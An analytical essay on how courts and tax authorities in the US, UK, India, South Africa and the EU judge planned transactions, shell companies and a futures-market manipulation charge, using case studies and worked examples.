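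The Federal Circuit set that ruling aside because the lower court had blended the step transaction doctrine with the economic substance doctrine. The two are separate, since a series of steps may form one transaction with plenty of substance, such as a merger, while a single step may have none. The government kept them apart in a dispute over a plan codenamed Project Soy. Tax Notes' *Economic Substance Doctrine Applies in Liberty Global Refund Suit* reports that the government asked the court to disregard the first three steps for lack of economic substance, and offered the step transaction doctrine only as an alternative.

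### The British question

British judges have put more weight on how likely the later steps were. In *Craven v White* (1988), the owners of a family business moved their shares into an offshore company while they were still negotiating to sell. In the House of Lords, Lord Oliver would combine the move with the later sale only if the rest of the plan was practically certain to happen when the owners made the move, and the move had no purpose except to save tax. The owners won by three judges to two because the sale could easily have fallen through when they moved the shares.

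This rule benefits taxpayers who act early, before a buyer has decided. It doesn't protect those who build in artificial doubt, because the Lords rejected that approach when they ruled against Scottish Provident's matching options.

### One reorganisation under all four tests

In an invented example, Ruth owns a bakery company that she started with almost nothing and that is now worth £2 million. A rival wants to buy it. If she sells her shares directly, she owes 20% tax on the gain, or £400,000. Her adviser suggests three steps instead:

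1. Ruth swaps her bakery shares for shares in a new holding company. The law does not tax such swaps.
2. The holding company sells the bakery to the rival for £2 million. The law does not tax this either, because it exempts companies that sell a subsidiary.
3. The holding company lends Ruth the £2 million without interest.

Ruth now has the cash and has paid no tax. If a court combines the steps, it treats her as having sold the bakery herself, and she owes the £400,000.

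In every row of the table, Ruth intends from the start to carry out all three steps. The rows differ in how certain the sale is when she swaps her shares, and in whether the holding company has another use. In the rows where it does, the holding company will also own her flour mill, so that a bank will lend to both businesses together.

| Position when Ruth swaps her shares | Binding commitment | Mutual interdependence | End result | British question |
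|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rival's bank may still refuse to fund the purchase; the holding company will also own the mill | Separate | Separate | Combined | Separate |
| The rival's bank may still refuse; the holding company has no other use | Separate | Combined | Combined | Separate |
| The rival has its money and has agreed the price, but nobody has signed; the holding company has no other use | Separate | Combined | Combined | Combined |
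| Everyone has signed contracts for all three steps; the holding company will also own the mill | Combined | Separate | Combined | Separate |

The end result test combines the steps every time because Ruth's intention never changes. It would also combine the steps of most honest mergers. The binding commitment test produces its oddest results in the last two rows. It keeps the steps separate when the holding company is useless and the sale is nearly certain, but combines them when the company has a real use, merely because Ruth has signed. The sale is certain in that last row, but a British court would still not combine the steps because the swap has a purpose besides tax.

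Since the American tests are alternatives, the IRS could argue for combining the steps in all four rows, while a British tax official would have a case only in the third. A case for combining the steps does not establish abuse in either country. If a court combines the steps of the £8 million refinancing, the result is a company that has changed banks, and the tax is probably the same as before. In Ruth's case the tax does change, so a reviewer still has to ask what the exemptions are for. A legislature that wants to let owners sell one business and put the money into another without an immediate tax bill may well accept the swap and the sale. The interest-free loan is harder to defend, because the money goes to Ruth personally.

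### Two share losses in Telangana

India's statute does not use these tests, but two rulings of the Telangana High Court show which facts can distinguish one planned loss from another. On 7 June 2024, the first ruling, *Oxford Ayyappa Consulting Services vs Principal Commissioner Of Income Tax* (Koshy, 2024), let the tax authority go ahead with GAAR proceedings. Lawyers call the case *Ayodhya Rami Reddy Alla*, after the investor who brought it.

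The taxpayer, Alla, had made a long-term gain on shares in one company of the Ramky group. According to the tax authority, a second group company, Ramky Estate and Farms, allotted new shares to Alla and a related company, Oxford Ayyappa, on 27 February 2019. On 4 March it gave its shareholders five free bonus shares for each share they held. On 14 March Alla sold original shares to another related company, ADR, at a loss of about 4.62 billion rupees, and set the loss against the gain.

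A bonus issue doesn't change the total value of a shareholder's holding. Someone who bought one share for 115 rupees before a five-for-one bonus issue then had six worth about 19.20 each. But Indian tax law attributed the whole purchase price to the original share, so selling it for 19.20 produced a tax loss of 95.80, although the seller still had five shares worth about 96. Tax lawyers call this bonus stripping. If the holder later sells the bonus shares, the full sale price counts as a gain, which partly reverses the advantage.

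The authority said that ADR did not have enough money to buy the shares. Oxford Ayyappa supplied the money, which later returned through other companies in the group. The authority also objected to a 3.5 billion rupee loan within the group. The borrower had five years to repay and a two-year break from repayments, yet the lender wrote off 2.885 billion rupees within two months of approving the loan and claimed that amount as a loss too.

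The taxpayer's main argument relied on India's existing rule against bonus stripping rather than on a business reason. At the time, that rule covered units in investment funds but not shares. The taxpayer argued that Parliament had left shares out deliberately and that the GAAR could not fill the gap. Koshy rejected this because the GAAR was the later law and applies despite anything else in the Act. He also described the bonus issue as an artificial arrangement with no practical justification.

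Wolters Kluwer's *India's Telangana High Court on The Writ Challenge Against GAAR Invocation* reads the ruling as deciding only whether the GAAR could apply, and reports a Supreme Court challenge to it. Parliament has since extended the specific rule to shares. Kulluru and Ramanan (2025), in *GAAR in practice*, see this as suggesting that the GAAR had not covered shares before, and think the court gave the point too little weight.

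In the second case, Anvida Bandi set a loss on HCL Technologies shares against a larger gain. TaxTMI (2025) published extracts from the judgment of 22 August 2025 in which the judges ask the authority's lawyer whether it had collected any material besides the timing. According to *Beyond The Clock* (Singh, 2025), the authority relied only on timing, and the court quashed the GAAR order.

| | *Alla* (2024) | *Bandi* (2025) |
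|---|---|---|
| Place of sale | Private sale | Stock exchange |
| Buyer | A related company | Unknown to the seller |
| Source of the buyer's money | The seller's group, by the authority's account | No evidence of a link to the seller |
| Control over the company that issued the shares | Within the same group | None; HCL is a large listed company |
| Seller's history | Received new shares days before the bonus issue | Had traded shares for years |
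| Question for the court | Could GAAR proceedings continue? | Could the panel's final order stand? |

It probably matters most that no one else was part of Bandi's plan. The Telangana court held that an arrangement needs at least two parties. Every sale has two, but Bandi's buyers were strangers who had agreed only to a price. In *Alla*, the group could decide when to issue the shares, who would buy them and where the buyer would get the money, so any step was unlikely to fail in practice. Bandi could count on finding a buyer, but not on the price.

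Selling on an open market is good evidence mainly because it makes such cooperation difficult. Kulluru and Ramanan warn against condemning a sale just because it happened off the exchange, since shares in unlisted companies have to change hands privately.

Her existing portfolio is weaker evidence. Khaitan & Co's *Telangana High Court quashes GAAR proceedings* (2025) shows that she bought the HCL shares that same year, so all she had beforehand was a habit of investing. By the end of the tax year she held shares worth about 319 million rupees and fund units worth about 476 million. Holdings of that size make one more trade look ordinary, but an experienced investor can plan a tax loss at least as well as a beginner. Singh notes that the court left open how it would treat a first-time investor with the same timing.

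### Whether the second investor also wanted the loss

One objection is that Bandi may have wanted her loss for tax reasons as much as Alla did. *Legal Decision Updates*, a digest from ICAI, India's institute of chartered accountants, states that she sold the shares "to generate a capital loss". Kulluru and Ramanan think she sold her original shares after a bonus issue that HCL appears to have made during the period, although the judgment does not record it.

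The figures fit their suggestion. Singh reports that Bandi sold shares for 173.5 million rupees at a loss of 176.5 million, so they had cost about 350 million. She lost almost exactly half of that, as an investor would by selling the original shares after a bonus issue of one new share for each old one. If that is what happened, Bandi was hardly poorer, because she still owned bonus shares worth about as much as her loss.

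A wish to save tax therefore cannot be the difference between the two cases. It should not be, because an investor who sells a fallen share in the last week of the tax year has the same wish. Saving tax may be her only reason for selling then, but the law lets people set losses against gains because they have lost money, as she has. Under *Bandi*, she does not have to invent a business reason for selling in March.

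It is less certain that Bandi herself belongs in this group. If she was bonus stripping, her best defence was that the law then permitted it with shares, but the same court had rejected that argument a year earlier. The judges found that the authority had not made its case, but they did not find that the loss was real. A reviewer with a similar file should look at what the investor still owned after the sale. If she has bonus shares that make good the loss, the fact that she sold on the open market does not settle whether there was abuse.

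### A takeover with two extra steps

The South African Tax Court dealt with a more elaborate plan on 3 July 2026. In that judgment, Francis (2026) ruled on appeals by seven companies that had sold a self-storage business, which appears under the invented name RASS. The sale, completed in February 2017, had four steps, each conditional on the others:

1. RASS declared a dividend of about R274.7 million to its existing shareholders, payable once the buyer's money arrived.
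2. The buyer paid RASS R280.3 million for new shares, which gave it 99.99% of the company. The excess over the dividend covered severance payments.
3. RASS used the buyer's money to pay the dividend.
4. The shareholders sold their old shares, by then almost worthless, to the buyer for R1,000.

South Africa exempts dividends that one resident company pays to another, so the sellers reported no capital gain. If they had sold directly for the same money, they would have owed substantial capital gains tax.

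All four American and British tests point towards combining these steps, but they would do the same for the steps in many ordinary takeovers. Francis did not condemn the sellers for planning, and he accepted that dividends, share issues and payments to owners are common before a sale. He examined the four steps as one arrangement because that was what the tax authority had assessed. The authority also tried to argue that the dividend and the share issue were an abusive arrangement by themselves. He struck that argument out as a new case raised too late, but he could still consider what each step contributed to the whole.

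On that point he separated the purpose of the deal from the purpose of its structure. Everyone agreed that the sellers had a genuine commercial reason to sell. But the buyer had first offered just to buy the shares or the business. The dividend and the new shares were added only after the sellers' tax adviser proposed them, and no witness could name any advantage they gave the buyer. A circular to shareholders in September 2016 gave the tax saving as the reason for the structure. Without the two extra steps, the sellers would have received the same cash and the buyer would still have owned the company.

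Francis contrasted this with an ordinary dividend before a sale. Suppose a company worth R100 million pays its owners R30 million of spare profits. The company is then worth R70 million, and the buyer pays that amount for it. RASS had never paid a dividend and did not have R274 million to distribute. The buyer supplied the money, so RASS was worth as much after the dividend as before.

The sellers replied that they would not have sold without the tax saving. They had earlier planned to bring in new investors and cash out only part of their holdings, which would not have triggered capital gains tax. Francis believed this evidence but did not accept the earlier plan as the comparison, because it would have left the sellers in control of the company. Following a Constitutional Court ruling of April 2026 against Absa Bank, he compared the deal with the same deal minus its avoidance features,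 rather than with what the sellers would otherwise have done. This approach stops taxpayers from escaping the GAAR by saying that they would not have done the deal, but it requires a judge to decide which features are the avoidance before making the comparison.

The case depended on that decision. South African law lets taxpayers choose a less taxed route when several lead to the same commercial result. An earlier taxpayer, Conhage, had used this principle to defend a sale and leaseback, one of several real ways to raise the capital it needed. Francis held that the dividend and share issue were "grafted onto the chosen route" to change the tax, rather than being another route to a sale. The buyer's own first offers were good evidence of how the parties would have dealt with each other if tax had not been a factor. In another case, without such evidence, one might successfully object that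 buying new shares is also a way to take over a company, and that nothing makes a direct purchase the normal method.

The sellers therefore lost on the tax, but Francis cancelled the 75% penalties for understating it. The sellers had relied in good faith on specific written advice about a question that was then unsettled, and had reported the arrangement to the authority in May 2017, before any audit.

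## Judging a company with no staff or premises

In the South African takeover, two of the four steps did nothing except change the tax. Tax authorities often suspect the same of a shell or letterbox company, which has no employees, no office and an address it shares with thousands of others. The suspicion makes sense if the company claims to run a factory, but it is weaker if the company's business is to own things or sign contracts, since that takes few people and little space.

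### Why some real companies have no staff

A holding company owns shares in other companies. In a typical year its directors might approve the accounts, vote at the subsidiaries' meetings and pay a dividend, which is a few days' work. The owners may still have good reasons to want the company. For example, a bank lending to a group of five businesses can take security over the shares of one holding company instead of dealing with all five.

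Investment funds are an even clearer case. The Investment Company Institute's *General Anti-Avoidance Rule Draft Guidelines Provide Little Guidance* (2012), a letter from the American funds' trade association to India's Expert Committee, explained that a fund typically has no employees and that its asset manager or firms the manager hires do all the work. Suppose twenty pension schemes each put €10 million into a fund that buys shares in young companies. A separate entity has to hold the money so that each scheme owns a known fraction and the manager's creditors cannot claim the money. The manager chooses the investments using its own staff, who also work on other funds. A second team inside the fund would duplicate their work at the pensioners' expense.

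The Institute was lobbying for its members, but it had found a real gap in India's draft guidelines. One example in the guidelines described a company as having "adequate manpower, capital and infrastructure" but did not specify how many people were adequate, so an official reviewing a fund could not tell from it whether having no staff was acceptable.

A company that sells a downloadable game needs little more than a contract with an app store, a bank account and someone to sign for it. Selling a million copies takes no more space than selling a thousand, and the programmers can work for another company in another country. If the app store accepts sellers only from certain countries, a company registered in one of them is valuable even if nobody goes to work there.

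Somebody does the work in all these businesses, so a reviewer can ask who does it and whether the company pays them a normal price. A fund that pays its manager a market fee is buying the services that employees would otherwise provide. The lack of staff is a more serious sign of avoidance if a company books large profits while people elsewhere in the group do its work for nothing.

### Nordcurrent's British subsidiary

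Nordcurrent, a Lithuanian company that makes and distributes electronic games, set up a subsidiary in the United Kingdom in 2009. According to the law firm Loyens & Loeff, it did so because of restrictions on selling games through app stores directly from Lithuania. Lithuania normally exempts dividends that a parent company receives from a taxed subsidiary elsewhere in the European Economic Area. After an inspection in 2023, the State Tax Inspectorate refused Nordcurrent this exemption for dividends it received in 2018 and 2019.

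The Court of Justice's judgment sets out the Inspectorate's evidence. The subsidiary's only employee was its director, who also managed seven other companies. It had no place of business or tangible assets of its own in the United Kingdom. A company registration service had supplied its address, where 97,110 undertakings were registered. The Inspectorate concluded that Nordcurrent's own employees, who had access to the platforms the subsidiary used, had really created and distributed the games.

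It demanded €586,722 in tax, €222,028 in interest and a fine of €176,017. Part of this concerned a separate issue, the €728,763 in commissions that Nordcurrent had paid the subsidiary and deducted from its profits. The judgment gives the tax on the dividends as about €3.2 million, but that must be the amount of the dividends themselves. At Lithuania's 15% rate, the tax on the dividends and commissions together would be about €590,000, close to the total tax demanded.

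Nordcurrent replied that the subsidiary had been a necessary intermediary until Nordcurrent could make its own agreements with the platforms. Selling games online required no premises, and the director could sign the standard contracts alone. Nordcurrent reached an agreement with Google's platform in 2017 and took over some of the distribution. In 2018 it also took over the risks of developing the games and the cost of advertising them. The subsidiary stopped distributing games at the end of 2019, and Nordcurrent wound it up in 2021.

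Nordcurrent's claim that it could not sell games directly from Lithuania in 2018 and 2019 needs checking, because it already had its agreement with Google. The claim could still be true if other platforms dealt only with the British company. The contracts with those platforms would show whether they did, and would be much better evidence than a visit to the registered office.

The number of companies at the address is the most striking fact in the file but probably the least useful. It shows that the subsidiary bought a cheap registration service, as a company with no need for an office would. The finding about Nordcurrent's employees matters more, because it suggests that the British company may have booked profits earned by people in Lithuania. But the usual remedy for that is to correct the prices the two companies charged each other, so that more of the profit is taxable in Lithuania,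 and taxing the dividends instead needs a separate justification.

### The three answers from the Court of Justice

Nordcurrent appealed to Lithuania's Tax Disputes Commission, an independent body that hears tax cases before they reach the courts. The commission asked the Court of Justice three questions about the anti-abuse rule in the EU directive on dividends between parent companies and subsidiaries.

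It first asked whether the rule applied at all, because the subsidiary was not a conduit company, one that receives income only to pass it on. The subsidiary had earned its profits by selling games in its own name, and without it there might have been no profits to distribute. The judges sided with the Inspectorate on this point, answering that conduit companies are only one example of abuse. The rule can cover any arrangement that lacks valid commercial reasons, provided that the other elements of abuse are present.

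The Inspectorate had looked only at the subsidiary's situation on the dates it paid the dividends, and had not disputed its earlier business or the reasons for founding it. The judges held that an authority may not apply a blanket rule of looking only at those dates. The ruling makes sense because a company may pay out in 2018 what it earned in 2015. If it was busy in 2015 and nearly dormant in 2018, its 2018 staff count is poor evidence of how it earned the money.

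But history can also count against a taxpayer. The judges accepted the French government's point that an arrangement that starts out genuine may become non-genuine if the group keeps it going after circumstances have changed. Loyens & Loeff think an artificial company can also become genuine, though the judgment doesn't mention this.

A reviewer therefore has to establish when each business reason applied. By Nordcurrent's account, its reason for using the subsidiary weakened from 2017 and disappeared by the end of 2019, when the subsidiary stopped trading. A group needs time to move contracts and close a company, so a delay of this length is not suspicious in itself. If Nordcurrent had kept the subsidiary for another five years just to hold money and pay dividends, the app store restrictions of 2009 would have been a weak defence.

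On the last question, the judges held that the exemption could not be refused simply because the subsidiary was non-genuine. Abuse also requires that a main purpose was to obtain an improper tax advantage. If a lack of staff and activity were enough to prove that purpose too, the requirement would never make a difference.

This left a dispute about what counts as a tax advantage. Lithuania, Belgium and France argued that it was the dividend exemption. On that view, every parent that received an exempt dividend would have the advantage, including parents of entirely ordinary companies. Nordcurrent and the European Commission wanted to compare the tax the group paid with what it would have paid otherwise. The judges agreed that the overall tax effect mattered, and that a higher tax rate in the United Kingdom was relevant to the subsidiary's purpose. Kofler, Prats and colleagues (2025) likewise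 conclude in *Nordcurrent Group* that looking at the exemption in isolation is not enough.

Sorainen, the firm that represented Nordcurrent, overstates the judgment by describing it as a ruling in its client's favour. The Tax Disputes Commission's *The Court of Justice ruled on a case* points out that the EU court does not assess the facts and cannot determine whether there was abuse in a particular case.

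### What the Lithuanian commission decided

According to the annual report for 2025 of the commission (Mokestinių ginčų komisija), it annulled the demand for tax on the dividends. It found that the subsidiary would have paid less tax if it had operated in Lithuania than it did in the United Kingdom, so the Inspectorate had not shown that Nordcurrent gained an advantage contrary to the directive.

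The reason is that the British tax rate was higher than Lithuania's 15%. The EU judgment reports Nordcurrent's statement that the British rate was 24%, but the main rate in 2018 and 2019 was 19%. The table shows the tax on €100 of profit at these rates.

| | British tax | Lithuanian tax | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidiary earns the profit; dividend exempt | €19 | €0 | €19 |
| Nordcurrent earns the profit itself in Lithuania | €0 | €15 | €15 |
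| Subsidiary earns the profit; dividend taxed | €19 | €12.15 | €31.15 |

The subsidiary cost the group €4 more than direct sales from Lithuania would have. Taxing the dividend would have doubled the group's bill compared with direct sales, and the directive exists to prevent such double taxation. A reviewer should use the tax a company actually paid where possible, because reliefs and old losses can mean that a company pays little tax despite a high rate.

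There is good reason, then, to call the flag a false positive on the dividends. It is less clear that the Inspectorate was wrong about the company. The commission found no improper advantage and therefore considered it unnecessary to decide whether the subsidiary was artificial, so nobody has ruled that it was a real business in 2018 and 2019. Zalasiński (2025), in *Application of the Parent-Subsidiary Directive General Anti-Avoidance Rule*, similarly notes that a company with little substance may be artificial because it has no proper enterprise, but is not necessarily a device for avoiding tax.

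The decision may also be hard to overturn. *Advised in a tax dispute*, by the law firm Motieka, explains that Lithuanian tax authorities cannot appeal the commission's findings of fact, and the comparison of the two tax burdens is largely a finding of fact.

### Why general presumptions failed

*Nordcurrent* belongs to a line of cases in which EU judges have refused to decide whether there was abuse by looking at only one feature of a company. The first was the Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2006), known as *Cadbury Schweppes*. The British confectionery group had two finance subsidiaries in Dublin, whose profits were taxed there at 10%. British law on low-taxed foreign subsidiaries added those profits to the parent's own taxable income. The group had chosen Dublin for its tax regime.

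The judges held that the United Kingdom could apply this charge only to wholly artificial arrangements. Even with a tax motive, a subsidiary was protected if objective factors that outsiders could check showed that it was really established in Ireland and carried on genuine economic activity there. The Court of Justice's press release lists premises, staff and equipment as the factors to look for.

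This test protects taxpayers who have an office. It is less helpful to a business that doesn't need one, and it may have encouraged officials to look for physical signs of a business, such as office space. Two rulings in 2017 made clear that such signs cannot be used as automatic rules.

France refused to exempt dividends paid to a parent company elsewhere in the EU if residents of non-EU countries controlled that parent, unless the parent proved that obtaining the exemption was not one of the main purposes of the ownership chain. *Judgment of the Court (Sixth Chamber)* (2017), usually called *Eqiom*, concerned dividends that a French company had paid to a Luxembourg parent, which a Swiss company owned through Cyprus. The Court of Justice rejected the French rule because it presumed abuse from the owners' residence and made the taxpayer disprove it before the authorities had produced even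 initial evidence.

Germany's rule was more relevant to companies without staff. It could deny relief to a foreign parent whose own shareholders would not have qualified for it if, for instance, the parent lacked suitable business facilities or earned too little from its own activities. Officials had to judge the parent alone and ignore the rest of its group. The Court of Justice's *Deister Holding* (2017) involved two such parents. Juhler Holding, a Danish company, had no offices of its own and used the premises and staff of other companies in its group. The other, a Dutch holding company, had rented an office and employed two people.

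The judges struck down the German rule too. The directive does not require a parent company to carry on a particular kind of economic activity. A parent that only manages its subsidiaries' shares, and earns all its income that way, is not a wholly artificial arrangement for that reason alone. Nor can an authority presume that a holding company is a sham just because it borrows a meeting room from its sister company. The authority must examine the whole situation, including the group's structure and strategy.

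The judges in both cases objected to the method, but they did not declare the companies honest. They objected again in *Nordcurrent*, when they stopped Lithuania from relying only on the dividend dates.

### Companies that only pass money on

Tax authorities did better in the 2019 judgments known as the Danish cases. The Court of Justice's *T Danmark* (2019) dealt with two disputes about dividends, and a parallel judgment dealt with interest. In one of the dividend disputes, an American group owned a Danish company through companies in Bermuda and Cyprus. Denmark would have taxed a dividend paid to Bermuda at 28%, but it could not normally tax one paid to Cyprus, because Cyprus is in the EU and the directive applied. The question was whether the Cypriot company was there to turn a taxed payment into an exempt one.

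According to the judges, such a conduit passes on all or nearly all of the dividends very soon after receiving them and keeps hardly any taxable profit. A contract may oblige it to pass the money on, or it may be unable in practice to use the money as it likes. Staff, premises and equipment are also relevant, but so are the company's management, balance sheet and costs, and a court must consider all of them in light of the kind of business the company does.

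The judges also made the authorities' task easier. A member state must refuse the exemption in cases of abuse even if its own law has no anti-abuse rule, and it does not have to identify who ultimately benefits from the money. This is consistent with *Eqiom* because the authority must still produce evidence about the particular chain of companies.

Staff numbers do little to distinguish these cases from *Nordcurrent*, since the British subsidiary and a typical conduit might each have one director and a rented address. A reviewer can distinguish them by comparing the tax due with and without the company in question. Nordcurrent would have paid less tax without its subsidiary, whereas Danish tax would have applied to the American group's dividend if it had been paid directly to Bermuda.

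The answer also depends on where the money ends up. If it had gone on to the United States, and Denmark's tax treaty with the United States would have exempted a dividend paid directly there, sending the money through Cyprus might have saved no tax. The judges in *T Danmark* accepted that a group in that position could not necessarily be blamed for its choice of structure.

Premises and staff don't clear a company either. In 2025 the Lithuanian tax disputes commission (Mokestinių ginčų komisija) sent another case to Luxembourg, about NEO GROUP, a company that had paid dividends to its parent in another EU country. According to the commission, the parent is a real, operating business. The tax authority objects to what happened further up the chain. The parent's shares were sold to a newly formed company outside the EU, which created a debt for the purchase price. Large sums from the dividends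 then reached the final owner, an individual, as loans and transferred claims.

The commission's questions included whether an authority may infer the chain from payments of similar size at similar times, and whether it matters that nothing showed NEO GROUP knew of the scheme. Kokott advised the EU judges on the case in May 2026 (*Opinion of Advocate General Kokott*). An inspector who visited the parent's offices would have found people at work but learned almost nothing about the disputed payments.

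### Tiger Global and the Mauritius route

India's largest recent dispute of this kind involves the American investment firm Tiger Global. The Delhi High Court's *Tiger Global International III Holdings versus The Authority for Advance Rulings* (2024) describes three Mauritian companies through which funds managed by the firm held shares in the Singapore parent of Flipkart, an online retailer. The shares' value came largely from India. In 2018 the three companies sold shares to Walmart as part of its $16 billion purchase of a controlling stake in Flipkart.

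The treaty between India and Mauritius had long allowed only the seller's country to tax most gains on shares, and Mauritius exempts such gains. The two countries changed this in 2016, but only for shares bought on or after 1 April 2017. The Tiger Global companies had bought their shares between 2011 and 2015, so they expected to pay no tax on the gain in either country.

The Mauritian companies had some features of letterbox companies. One of them, Tiger Global International II Holdings, had a single investment and three directors, two of whom lived in Mauritius and one of whom was connected with the American manager. Its tax losses were around $40,000 a year, which suggests that it cost very little to run. But a fund company with one investment and an outside manager would look much the same. The company said that its money came indirectly from almost 500 investors in 30 jurisdictions and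 that none came from the manager. It also had a certificate of tax residence from the Mauritian authorities.

In March 2020 India's Authority for Advance Rulings, which told investors beforehand how a deal would be taxed, called the companies mere conduits. It refused to rule on their treaty claim because the deal appeared designed to avoid tax. In August 2024 the Delhi High Court set this decision aside. The court gave great weight to the residence certificates and held that the treaty protected the older shares.

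India's Supreme Court reversed the High Court on 15 January 2026. It held that a residence certificate does not stop officials from examining whether a company has real substance, and that India's GAAR can apply to a tax benefit that arises after 1 April 2017 even if the investment was made before then. The companies therefore lost the exemption.

If Tiger Global's partnerships in the Cayman Islands had held the Flipkart shares directly, the Mauritian treaty would not have protected them. The Mauritian companies therefore brought a real tax advantage, like the Cypriot company in the Danish case and unlike Nordcurrent's subsidiary. That advantage is a better argument for the Indian authorities than the size of the board.

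It still leaves open whether India had agreed to give that advantage. In 2003 the Supreme Court upheld official guidance that accepted Mauritian residence certificates, and reasoned that a developing country might tolerate this use of a treaty to attract capital. When India later renegotiated the treaty, it spared existing holdings, which an investor could reasonably have read as a promise. The company's 2017 accounts show that it did, because it treated only investments made from April 2017 onwards as exposed to the GAAR. The case is settled against Tiger Global, but the investors' objection was about the treaty's purpose, and having more employees in Mauritius would not have answered it.

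### The EU's attempt to set a minimum

In December 2021 the European Commission proposed a directive, known as Unshell, that would have defined a minimum presence for companies across the EU. It targeted companies that earned mostly passive income, such as dividends and interest, had significant cross-border activity, and outsourced their administration and important decisions. These companies would have had to report whether they had premises for their own use, an active bank account in the EU, and either a suitably qualified local director or mainly local full-time staff. A company that lacked any of these would have been presumed to be a shell and could have lost its benefits under the EU's tax directives.

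A company could have rebutted the presumption, or asked for an exemption if it brought its owners no tax benefit. This made the proposal more careful than the French and German rules overturned in 2017. But the proposal relied on signs that are easy to buy, such as an office and a local director. A group that saves millions through a conduit can afford these, while an honest holding company would have to pay for them without needing them. The proposal exempted regulated funds, but not all the companies through which those funds invest.

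EU member states never reached the unanimous agreement that tax directives require. In June 2025 their finance ministers ended work on the proposal and decided to clarify existing reporting rules instead.

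## Judging a trading strategy that its regulators did not foresee

The officials in the tax cases usually knew what kind of scheme they were looking for. A reviewer has a harder job when the actor has understood a product or a set of rules better than its designers did, as an AI system can also do with a task. The profit then looks unearned, and the conduct behind it looks odd because it is new.

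*CFTC v. Wilson*, which a federal judge in New York decided on 30 November 2018, concerned a trading strategy that regulators had not foreseen. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, had accused the trader Donald Wilson and his firm DRW of manipulating the price of an interest rate contract in 2011.

### A contract worth more than its benchmark

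In an interest rate swap, one side pays a fixed rate on an agreed sum and the other pays a rate that moves with the market. Neither side hands over the sum. The side that pays the fixed rate gains when interest rates rise, and traders in this market called it the long side. The price of a swap is the fixed rate.

Banks and trading firms used to negotiate nearly all swaps privately. The contract in this case was a future that copied a swap but traded on a small exchange called IDEX. Each day the exchange's clearinghouse calculated the change in the contract's value, and the losing side paid that amount to the winning side in cash, which is called a margin payment.

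Margin payments favour the long side. When rates rise, it receives cash that it can invest at the higher rate. When rates fall, it pays cash, which it can borrow at the lower rate. In a private swap, a side that receives cash as security normally pays interest on it, so the benefit disappears.

A hypothetical contract on $100 million has one year left and a fixed rate of 3%. Rates are equally likely to jump to 4% or drop to 2% today, and will then stay there. A change of one percentage point is worth $1 million over the year. For simplicity, the losing side pays the full $1 million in margin at once.

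| Result for the long side | Rates rise to 4% | Rates fall to 2% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private swap | +$1,000,000 | −$1,000,000 | $0 |
| Interest earned or paid on the margin | +$40,000 | −$20,000 | +$10,000 |
| Exchange contract | +$1,040,000 | −$1,020,000 | +$10,000 |

The other side loses $10,000 on average. To make the contract fair, the long side should pay $10,000 more for the year, which is 0.01 of a percentage point on $100 million. So if private swaps trade at 3%, this contract should trade at 3.01%. Traders call the difference the convexity effect, which grows when a contract lasts longer or rates move more.

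DRW noticed that the exchange contract was trading as if this difference did not exist. According to Goelman's *Decision in DRW Makes It Even Harder For The CFTC To Prove*, DRW built up a long position with a notional value of $300 million and waited for the price to rise. The price stayed low, partly because of the way the exchange set it. Margin payments depended on an official settlement price, and when there were no bids on the exchange, it took that price from the private market, where the product lacked the exchange contract's main advantage.

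### What the regulator saw

Wilson acquired software for sending bids straight to the exchange, and DRW began bidding above the private market's rate. Goelman puts the number of bids at more than 2,500 in the first half of 2011. In its 2013 complaint, the CFTC alleged that DRW had made at least $20 million and that its trading partners had lost the same amount. The regulator relied on four signs:

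- DRW repeatedly bid between 2:45 and 3:00 in the afternoon, the window in which the exchange set the settlement price.
- Nobody accepted the bids, so they produced no trades.
- The higher price increased the margin payments on the position DRW already held.
- DRW admitted that it wanted to move the price.

Tax officials almost never get an admission like the last of these. DRW did not dispute the other facts either. Traders disparagingly call it "banging the close" when someone concentrates orders in the minutes that fix a price.

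Still, an honest trader could have produced all of these signs. Anyone who thinks a settlement price is wrong has to bid in the window, because bids at other times don't affect it. Someone who thinks a contract is too cheap will usually have bought some already. The lack of trades may even count in DRW's favour, since other traders could have profited by selling to DRW if its bids had been too high, though this evidence is weaker because the market had very few traders. The admission shows only that DRW wanted a higher price, which is innocent if the existing price was too low.

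### Why the regulator lost

To prove manipulation, the CFTC had to show that DRW could influence the price, that an artificial price existed, that DRW caused it, and that DRW specifically intended to cause it. Judge Richard Sullivan found that the CFTC had proved only that DRW could influence the price.

The CFTC had hoped that an intention to affect the price would be enough to prove manipulation. Bracewell's *Court Clarifies Standard For CFTC Price-Based Manipulation Charge* reports that the court rejected this in September 2016, before the trial. Any large buyer knows that its bids may push a price up, and if that knowledge made bidding illegal, only traders too small to affect prices could trade safely.

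At trial, the CFTC argued that the price was artificial because DRW, not supply and demand, had set it. Sullivan called this circular. A bid from someone willing to buy is demand, so the price isn't artificial just because the bid moved it. Jim Hamilton's blog (2018) reports that Sullivan also described conclusions of the CFTC's expert witness as "absurd" and "near religious".

Sullivan wrote that "it is not illegal to be smarter than your counterparties in a swap transaction". He gave great weight to DRW's willingness to trade at the prices it bid. Other traders could have accepted any of the bids, which DRW would then have had to honour. The CFTC offered no evidence of the contract's fair value, so it could not show that the bids exceeded that value.

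A trader can be willing to honour a bid and still be distorting the price with it. Suppose DRW had known that a bid was 0.05 of a percentage point too high. On a $300 million position with one year left, a rise of that size would bring in $150,000 of margin for as long as the higher price lasted. If somebody accepted the bid on a $10 million contract, DRW would overpay by only $5,000.

The biggest gap in the regulator's case was therefore the lack of evidence on fair value. An expert could have estimated the convexity effect and compared the result with DRW's bids day by day. Bids below the estimate would have cleared DRW, and bids well above it would have been much better evidence of manipulation than the time of day DRW made them.

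The flag may have been a false positive, or the CFTC may just have failed to prove its case. The contract's mechanics support DRW, because anyone can check that keeping the interest on margin makes the long side more valuable. Goelman also thinks the opinion suggests that Sullivan agreed with Wilson about the true price. It is less certain whether all 2,500 bids stayed within the extra value.

### Whether manipulation is now too hard to prove

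Goelman ran the CFTC's enforcement division for part of the case, so he is not neutral, but his objection is serious. Most traders can give a reason why their preferred price is right, and most defendants can find an economist who agrees. If believing that the price is right is a defence, the regulator has to prove that the belief is a pretext. He adds that the circularity Sullivan disliked is built into the law, which defines an artificial price as one that does not reflect supply and demand.

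He also cites *Parnon*, an earlier ruling from the same court, which compared the actual price with the price that would have existed without the defendant's conduct. If the actual price was higher, it could count as artificial. Used alone, that comparison would count against every buyer whose bid raised a price, because it measures the buyer's influence but not whether the new price was worse than the old one.

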